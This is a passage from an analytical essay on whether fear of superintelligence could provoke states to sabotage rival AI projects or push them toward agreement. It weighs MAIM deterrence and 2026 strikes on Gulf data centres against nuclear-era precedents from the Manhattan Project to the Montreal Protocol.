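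Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on their beliefs and may fear a decisive advantage even if it is impossible. But he also says China might not want to attack, because it could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal the results and try to put them to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private company.

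### Awareness on one side and on both

These arguments create a dilemma for anyone who wants to warn governments. Clark discussed it in the newsletter Import AI in 2025, when covering Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND paper on preventive attack. Asked whether the AI race makes war more likely, Clark's answer was "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Clark wrote that most people would think it crazy to keep policymakers uninformed, but that this didn't fully resolve the dilemma. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may be less likely to start a preventive war, but may also underestimate the danger of losing control.

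Supporters of MAIM have the opposite problem, since a threat deters only those who understand the reason for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that governments must already believe in MAIM for it to work. Delaney therefore lists raising China's concern about a race to superintelligence as one policy for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. Anyone who follows this advice deliberately makes sabotage more likely, hoping the threat of it will restrain the United States.

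Whether the threat of sabotage leads to restraint depends heavily on what the leading state believes about its own project, and a state that fears its own AI is much easier to deter. In the earlier example, a racer that feared only sabotage would continue unless the chance of it was above 95%. Suppose the racer also believes that its own AI has a 15% chance of causing a disaster five times as bad as winning is good. Completing the project is then worth only 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 instead of 1, and with the same project cost of 0.05, a 50% chance of sabotage is enough to stop it.

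If only the trailing state is afraid, it has a stronger motive for sabotage, but the leader still thinks winning is worth almost any risk. This is probably the most dangerous combination. If both states fear the AI itself, the leader gives up less by stopping and can stop without seeming to surrender. Delaney suggests that the United States could attribute a slowdown to its own safety concerns. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway" to cooperation, because states that can disable each other's projects can enforce an agreement and have a reason to allow inspections. That seems plausible if both states already find an agreement attractive. It is less plausible for a state that is aware only of AI's power, which could respond to threats by hiding its project and working faster.

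### Attacks on data centres

The clearest public case of a state attacking the kind of infrastructure AI depends on is Iran's drone attacks on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The drones damaged the data centres early in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported Iran's further claim in July that it had hit the Bahrain site with cruise missiles.

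In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon data centres in both countries were still offline. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reported that some customers lost data permanently.

Fear of superintelligence doesn't seem to have motivated the attacks on Gulf data centres. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a reprinted CNN report, describes an Iranian strategy of countering military strength with economic damage, which also involved attacks on refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) stresses that the data centres also served the American military. Mueller had pointed out in 2025 that AI facilities could be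 attacked in wars with other causes.

The strikes still bear on the argument over MAIM because they show that a state will attack data centres in wartime and that physical damage can last more than six months, the delay Delaney used to define successful sabotage. But losing a few sites doesn't stop a company that has others. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon had given no date for recovery. It also reported that the Emirates were considering underground data centres, the kind of fortification Hendrycks and colleagues want states to forgo. Iran was already at war, so it had less to lose from escalation than China or the United States would if either attacked the other in peacetime.

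As of December 2026, no government was publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project because it feared superintelligence. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be hard to conceal, so it's fairly safe to conclude that none has happened. Covert sabotage is harder to rule out, because the victim might not recognise it or might prefer not to admit it.

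## What did states do when they feared a rival's nuclear weapon?

Governments have feared a rival's future nuclear weapon many times since 1939, when physicists realised that an enemy might build an atomic bomb. They usually responded by building more weapons of their own. Some attacked the rival's programme, while others planned an attack but didn't carry it out, and the rival built its bomb.

### The race against a German bomb

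In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt written by the physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czechoslovak mines it now controlled. This is a close precedent for the worry that warnings about AI could lead to racing, because the people most afraid of the weapon were urging their own government to work on it.

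The letter achieved little at first. Roosevelt set up a committee, which began with a grant of $6,000. American work grew quickly only after a British committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb would work and could be ready in time to affect the war. The Manhattan Project began in 1942, employed more than 130,000 people and cost nearly $2 billion. Fear of Germany explains why scientists pressed for a bomb, but the American government spent heavily only after the British committee judged one feasible.

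Germany began nuclear research in April 1939. Early in 1942, the German army decided that the work wouldn't produce a weapon soon enough to affect the war and gave up control of the project. The scientists who carried on worked mainly on a reactor, which never sustained a chain reaction. The United States was spending heavily to beat a rival that had largely dropped out, but it had no way of knowing this.

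Meanwhile, the Allies attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which the German reactor needed. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes a failed British commando raid in 1942 and an attack in November 1943 in which hundreds of bombs set production back by a few months. Between those attacks, Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy-water equipment, but the Germans repaired it within months. When Germany tried to move its heavy water out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry. Sabotage worked here only because the Allies kept repeating it, and the reactor project it held back was not close to producing a bomb. The Allies were also already at war with Germany, so the attacks did not risk starting one.

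By early 1944, British intelligence believed that Germany had no large bomb project. An American scientific team confirmed this from papers it captured in Strasbourg that November. Work on the American bomb continued anyway. The United States was still fighting Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat later recalled hearing Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left the project once he learned that Germany had given up, but almost none of his colleagues did.

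The first test came ten weeks after Germany surrendered. That month, Szilard and about 70 other scientists on the project petitioned President Harry Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb, but the petition never reached him. Szilard had helped start the project by warning about Germany, but he could not stop it when that danger disappeared.

### Why the United States did not attack first

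From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too. The United States faced a severe form of the commitment problem, and some Americans concluded, as the theory predicts, that it should strike first. Groves wrote in early 1946 that a truly ruthless America would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before the country became a threat. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace. Days later General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week. Truman's administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson.

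Some people in the US government continued to consider preventive war. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower asked in a memo whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. The next year, a study group working for the military chiefs suggested considering whether to provoke a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower then approved a policy that rejected both preventive war and attempts to provoke war.

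American officials had several reasons not to launch a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. American intelligence was also poor: the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and that summer the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date. By the time the United States had enough bombs, the Soviet Union could strike back. A secret policy review of 1950 added that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. Because the review was not written for the public, this objection probably carried some weight.

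The United States raced instead. In January 1950 Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, though the government's atomic energy advisers had opposed it. One of his main questions was whether the Soviets could build one too. The American stockpile grew from about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

President John F. Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme. According to Fuhrmann, the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Nikita Khrushchev on whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

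After Kennedy's death, a State Department analyst, Robert Johnson, argued against a strike. He thought that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power and that an attack would delay it by only a few years. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and China tested its bomb a month later. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a strike on suspected plutonium plants might have missed the plant that enriched the uranium.

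Robert Johnson argued that China's bomb wouldn't be decisive, which is a claim about what the theory calls the winner's advantage. He didn't claim that China was friendly or that its bomb was harmless. Officials who accept his argument have much less reason to attack, whatever they think of the rival.

### The missile gap

The Americans who feared a German bomb overestimated how close Germany was to building one. The public alarm that followed Khrushchev's exaggerations about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s was a similar mistake. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962. Eisenhower doubted that there was a "missile gap", partly because of photographs from secret spy flights, but he couldn't publish them without revealing the flights. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won.

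In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. But the American build-up continued because Kennedy had promised more missiles, the Air Force wanted thousands, and Congress was willing to pay. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara said in 1967 that the United States had built more than it needed because it had planned for what the Soviets might build rather than what they were building.

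The Soviet Union was now far behind. It put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for this, and had overtaken the United States in land-based long-range missiles by about 1970. Americans' false belief that they were behind had helped to create the large Soviet force they feared. Public alarm made the mistake harder to correct, because it had won votes for politicians and budgets for the armed forces. Something similar could happen if a government wrongly believed that a rival was close to superintelligence, especially if the evidence against that belief was secret.

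### Did bombing Osirak delay an Iraqi bomb?

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Israel wanted to destroy the reactor before it became dangerous to bomb, and Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* judges the raid a success by that standard. It is harder to say whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb.

Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that it didn't, at least not substantially. One reason is that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg of plutonium, and estimates of how much Osirak could have produced varied enormously. The last column shows how long producing 5 kg would take at each estimated rate.

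| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | Under 3 months |

All these time estimates depend on Iraq being able to hide what it was doing. To get enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraqi scientists would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times while French technicians and international inspectors watched. If they had noticed, France could have cut off the fuel.

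After the raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein freed a leading physicist who had been in prison since 1979 and put him to work on a secret bomb programme. Reiter reports that the nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the damage there, while its scientists worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. By 1990 the head of the programme expected to have enough material for a bomb in 1993 or 1994.

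Tamsett draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which was harder to make, and that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq probably wouldn't have had one by then anyway, because it hadn't solved several other problems of bomb design.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used newer Iraqi sources and found that both sides were partly right. The attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but it also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route. Even so, ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons. Reiter thinks Saddam had already ordered a bomb in 1979, but his source is the memoir of a scientist whose reliability others dispute. Braut-Hegghammer's account seems more convincing because it explains both why the programme grew and why it took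 so long.

The raid looks more successful in hindsight because the Gulf War and the inspections that followed it ended Iraq's programme. Even the bombing in 1991 was not enough on its own, and some facilities escaped it because the United States didn't know about them.

Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 had no such result. Syria bulldozed the site and isn't known to have tried again. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* suggests why the results might differ. Limited attacks can halt a programme for a time, but a state with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by stepping up its efforts. In AI, the most likely targets would be the United States and China, which have the most expertise and could rebuild most easily.

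### Sabotage and bombing in Iran

Iran's enrichment programme has faced covert sabotage and open attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at the Natanz plant by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. The United States and Israel reportedly built it but have never officially admitted this. The worm probably destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. American officials privately claimed a delay of 18 months to two years, but international inspectors recorded rising output of enriched uranium in 2010, and Iran had more than twice as many centrifuges three years later.

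Stuxnet succeeded for a time because Iranian engineers didn't know that anyone was attacking them. That secrecy meant it couldn't also serve as a warning, as early strikes are supposed to do under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, gives the best public estimate of the delay. Before the strikes, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb, and afterwards they estimated nine months to a year. The bombing therefore added about six months, the same delay Delaney used to define successful sabotage of an AI project.

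The estimate didn't change during the first two months of the 2026 war, partly because American forces concentrated on conventional targets. Israel's killing of nuclear scientists may have set Iran back further than estimated.

These estimates measure how fast Iran could build a bomb if it decided to, and it may not try. According to PTI's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026), the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, said in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities since June 2025.

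But the strikes made the programme much harder to monitor. The IAEA had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the agency didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It also couldn't verify a stock of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

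In June 2026, a provisional deal between the United States and Iran raised hopes of new inspections (India TV News, *Iran nuclear sites to face UN checks soon?*, 2026). In November, however, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring couldn't proceed under the threat of attack, but reaffirmed its commitment to inspections (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

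Iran's intentions are harder to judge. It denies wanting a bomb, and American intelligence agencies believe it stopped work on a warhead in 2003. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) argued in September that Iran may have more reason to build one. The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* (2026) reported that Western officials saw a greater risk of secret weapons work than before the first strikes. Without inspections, nobody can be sure whether such work is happening, which gives an attacker a reason to attack again.

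Iran's response suggests that carrying out threats of sabotage may make inspections harder to obtain, although Hendrycks and colleagues hope for the opposite. The case only partly tests their proposal, because Iran couldn't do comparable damage to American or Israeli nuclear facilities, so neither attacker had to accept inspections in return.

### Which programmes do states attack?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Three things made this more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state with the programme, and widely differing foreign policy interests.

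The size of these effects is uncertain. Fuhrmann and Kreps's coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is clearly positive, but it could be small or very large. Other researchers reran their data and code in 2020 and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the pattern would hold in new data.

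Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred attacks. Some individual cases seem to conflict with this finding. In his later survey, Fuhrmann says that the United States decided against attacking Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because it feared the military costs, and that India dropped a plan to bomb a Pakistani plant partly because it feared condemnation. The discrepancy may come from what the researchers counted. If a study counts serious plans together with attacks, a government that prepares a strike and then abandons it out of fear is still counted as willing to attack.

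The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the cases most relevant to a race between them are outside this study. Fuhrmann's survey includes serious discussion of attacking nuclear-armed states, such as Soviet plans to strike China in 1969, but the only actual attack it records on such a state is from 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at an Israeli nuclear site and missed. The survey also suggests that attacks are more attractive when a state has one essential facility, as in Iraq and Syria, than when it has many. All the non-nuclear states that were attacked had undemocratic governments, so this record gives little direct support for predicting a Chinese attack on American AI.

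### A weapon that could turn on its maker

The people who feared a German, Soviet or Iraqi bomb feared what an enemy would do with it, and rarely worried that it would escape the enemy's control and destroy everyone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the harm from losing control would be close to zero for a bomb, and both states would race. Nuclear history is therefore better evidence of how states react to a technology's power than of how they would react to the danger of losing control of it.

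The Manhattan Project did face one possible danger to the people building the bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led part of the project, reportedly told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have stopped work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations, said that the reaction was impossible and that the figure was a misunderstanding. The scientists checked this danger before testing the bomb, even though they believed for much of that time that they were racing Hitler. They could settle the question with physics they understood, whereas AI researchers have no comparable calculation.

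This difference could make sabotage either more or less likely. Fuhrmann considers it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear plants in the early 1950s, because Washington didn't expect Britain to use the weapon against it. An AI that nobody could control would be dangerous whoever built it, so even a friendly country might have a reason to interfere. But the builder would have the same reason to stop. A state that discovered a serious danger in a rival's AI could start by showing the rival what it had found. Israel had no evidence in 1981 that would have made Iraq want its reactor less.

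## When has public alarm helped to produce agreement between rivals?

Fear of nuclear weapons also led rivals to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, but over the next four decades they stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere, renounced biological weapons, scrapped a whole class of missiles and joined a treaty to protect the ozone layer. Public alarm came before several of these agreements, but that doesn't prove it caused them. Better evidence comes from what leaders said in private, what each side could check, and whether the agreement lasted.

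### The scientists' campaign and the Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb tried to frighten the public into supporting international control. "I write this to frighten you," the chemist Harold Urey told readers of Collier's magazine in January 1946. In a letter to the Ad Council that year, another scientist, William Higinbotham, argued that some form of international control was essential because there was no defence against atomic weapons and the United States couldn't keep the secret for long (Smithsonian Magazine, *Atomic Energy Campaign*, 2023).

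The scientists influenced policy. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the most detailed American proposal of the period. Its premise was that inspections alone couldn't stop a country from secretly making bombs. A United Nations authority would therefore own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous work, leaving countries to run power stations on fuel treated to make it useless for weapons. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. The assumption about fuel was wrong, because no treatment could make it permanently useless for bombs.

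President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it much tougher. Under his version, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its secrecy about its research and its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, which meant that only the United States would disarm, since no other country had any yet. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union, which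 could veto it in the Security Council, abstained along with Poland.

Stalin had probably made up his mind long before. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), he had reacted to Hiroshima by giving the Soviet bomb top priority, and reportedly told the programme's leaders, "The balance has been destroyed!" The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that outside opinion did affect Soviet diplomacy. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Within weeks, Stalin had publicly endorsed strict international control and approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. But work on the bomb continued, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

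American leaders weren't very committed either. Zaidi and Dafoe find that most didn't worry much about an arms race, because they expected to stay ahead for years. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes Oppenheimer's later verdict that Baruch's plan was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

The public was less alarmed than the scientists' articles might suggest. Eberhart (1947) reported on interviews with Americans in the summer of 1946, while the plan was under discussion. About 98% had heard of the bomb and nearly everyone understood its power, but half said they weren't worried at all and only a quarter admitted they were worried. Most of the unworried accepted that the bomb was dangerous and left the problem to the government. A third of those interviewed couldn't say what the United Nations was for. The rest overwhelmingly opposed giving it control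 of the bomb, and most of them thought this meant giving the secret to foreigners. Many of the same people expected other countries to have the bomb soon anyway.

Eugene Rabinowitch, who had himself campaigned for international control, wrote in 1951 that the scientists had left Americans "half-educated". He thought people had learned that the bomb was terrible but not that negotiation was the way to escape it, so they wanted more bombs. Karnofsky later had the same worry about AI. Eberhart's interviews support the first half of Rabinowitch's complaint. They give less support to the idea that the campaign drove the arms race, since it had frightened so few people by 1946. The first Soviet test and the Korean War gave Americans other reasons to want more bombs.

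Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed even with better diplomacy. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet military weaknesses. The same problem came up again when the two governments discussed nuclear tests.

### Fallout and the test ban

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive dust on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to the death of one of its crew. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that five years later scientists found radioactive deposits in wheat and milk in the northern United States. Fallout could make people worry about their own government's tests even if they had never worried about Soviet missiles.

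*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how this alarm reached the White House. President Eisenhower told his National Security Council in May 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that a moratorium on testing could show otherwise. His atomic energy officials insisted the tests were harmless, and he was reluctant to overrule them. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests, which put the United States under great pressure to follow. That August, Eisenhower agreed to a one-year halt if the Soviet Union and Britain joined.

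The three governments then spent years arguing over how to verify a permanent ban. Tests in the atmosphere were fairly easy to detect from a distance. American aircraft had discovered the first Soviet test in 1949 by sampling the air over the Pacific. But small underground explosions looked like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It first asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory.

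Suppose the Soviet Union had hidden some secret tests among those 100 tremors, and inspectors had chosen sites at random and recognised every test they visited. The chance of catching at least one would have been:

| Inspections a year | One secret test | Ten secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (first American figure) | 20% | 90% |
| 8 (later American figure) | 8% | 58% |
| 5 (Kennedy's lowest) | 5% | 42% |
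| 3 (highest Soviet offer) | 3% | 27% |

Real inspectors would have had a better chance because they would have gone to the most suspicious sites first. By early 1963 the two sides were only a few inspections apart, but neither would give way. Republican senators wanted an ironclad system. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

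The informal halt had collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. That October the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war, and afterwards both wanted to ease tensions. The Arms Control Association reports that in July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because it avoided the question of inspections. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August.

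The treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, although France and China continued theirs. Burr and Montford call it a significant success for public health. A later American government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground and made them routine. The American military chiefs supported the treaty only on conditions that included further testing.

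### The freeze movement and the INF Treaty

Public alarm rose again after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, promising a nuclear build-up. A campaign to freeze American and Soviet arsenals won the Democratic Party's support, and huge crowds in Western Europe protested against American plans to station new missiles there. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km.

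Wittner argues in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that the protesters deserve much of the credit. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", an offer not to deploy the new missiles if the Soviet Union removed its own. He later wrote that it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". An American official joked to a leader of the protests that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. Some officials thought the offer was cynical, since the Soviet Union would have had to remove 1,100 missiles in exchange for a promise not to deploy missiles that didn't yet exist. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, accepted it in the hope that the Soviet Union would never agree to it.

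The offer then became difficult to withdraw. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles also limit American missile defences. He told colleagues that this would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world", according to notes from the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, thought abandoning the American proposal would be "political dynamite". The offer, which may have been made partly to calm protesters, became a treaty.

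Wittner also shows that alarm affected the administration's budget. Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles Reagan wanted, and even for those, senators demanded a serious commitment to disarmament in return. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled treating the freeze campaign as a threat to both the weapons programme and the president's re-election.

Reagan's diary gives less support than popular accounts often do to the idea that the television film *The Day After* changed his thinking about nuclear war. The film, which showed a nuclear attack on Kansas, was broadcast on 20 November 1983. Lawfare's *The Chatter Podcast*, an interview with the film's director, says that it changed Reagan's thinking and so helped to alter history. In his *Diary Entry* of 10 October 1983, Reagan wrote that the film was very effective and had left him "greatly depressed", but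 he concluded that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. In his *Diary Entry* of 18 November 1983, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that the administration would use it to argue for continuing its existing policy.

The same entry mentions two other possible influences, a "most sobering" briefing on nuclear war plans and Reagan's belief that Soviet leaders were so afraid of an attack that someone should reassure them. Two months later he gave a conciliatory speech calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons. The film may have contributed to the speech, but he had proposed the zero option two years before he saw it. He had also said publicly in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

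Fear of nuclear winter may also have influenced the 1987 INF Treaty. In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and freeze much of the world. If so, an attacker might destroy itself even without retaliation, which makes this an unusually pure case of awareness of danger. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus to act. But he said this thirteen years after the treaty, which removed only a small part of the two arsenals and left more than enough weapons to cause a nuclear winter if the calculations were right.

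President George Bush gave a different explanation in 1992, saying that "peace through strength" had worked and that the government hadn't listened to the freeze campaign. His explanation has some merit. The protesters failed to stop the American deployment in 1983, and once the missiles were in Europe, Gorbachev could trade his own for their removal. Wittner replies that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American military power had intimidated them. But Wittner perhaps gives too little weight to the change of leader in Moscow, since the protests peaked before Gorbachev took power in 1985 and the treaty came only afterward.

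Reagan was also unusual in seeking "the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal recorded in declassified minutes from December 1984 that War on the Rocks quotes. When Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to abolish them, Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down", as the National Security Archive reports. Public pressure may have mattered partly because it helped a president who already disliked nuclear weapons to overrule his advisers.

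Gorbachev accepted the on-site inspections that Khrushchev had feared, and by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile.

### The treaty that nobody could check

In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, rivals agreed to a ban without any way to check compliance. Public concern in the United States had grown after March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army site in Utah that tested nerve gas. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. His advisers thought that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that poorer countries might copy them.

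The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Non-aligned countries asked for strict verification, but negotiators left it out, according to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025). The treaty instead relies on consultation and complaints to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Cross (2021) reports that American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept on-site inspections.

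As it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. It hid much of the work in an organisation called Biopreparat, and the University of Kent's *Biopreparat* reports that the full extent of the violation emerged only in the 1990s. When the United States and Britain complained in 1990, the Soviet government sent a false denial. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, delivered the text to the foreign ministry, where the deputy foreign minister told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true," according to a 2013 presentation from the University of Maryland.

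Alibek later wrote that he had believed the United States was running a secret programme too, until he toured American sites in 1991 and found no evidence of one. If Soviet leaders shared his belief, they may have thought they were keeping up with a rival that was cheating. In a trust game, that belief is enough to make a player abandon restraint, and the convention gave neither side much evidence that the other was complying. Or Soviet leaders may have seen an advantage in being the only side with the weapons. Inspections would have helped in the first case by reassuring them that the United States was complying, and in the second by making it harder for them to cheat.

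### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with a danger that no country could inflict on its rivals without also harming itself. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were rising into the stratosphere and destroying ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause skin cancer. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, which newspapers soon called the ozone hole.

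The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole increased public alarm, but it didn't lead directly to the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole played no explicit part in the talks because scientists hadn't yet established its cause. Public alarm did help him at home. When the press reported in 1987 that the interior secretary preferred hats and sunglasses to regulation, the resulting ridicule weakened the treaty's opponents inside the government.

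The economics were also unusually favourable. Spray cans could use other gases or simple pumps at little cost. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could expect to sell the substitutes needed in refrigerators too. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped because they would cost more and nobody had to buy them. Regulation would create demand for them. American officials estimated that preventing skin cancers was worth so much that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. On that estimate, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

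The protocol first required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments phased the chemicals out. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Scientists could check compliance by sampling the air, which did not require the consent of the government being checked. In 2018 they noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

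### Did alarm matter, or only interests and technology?

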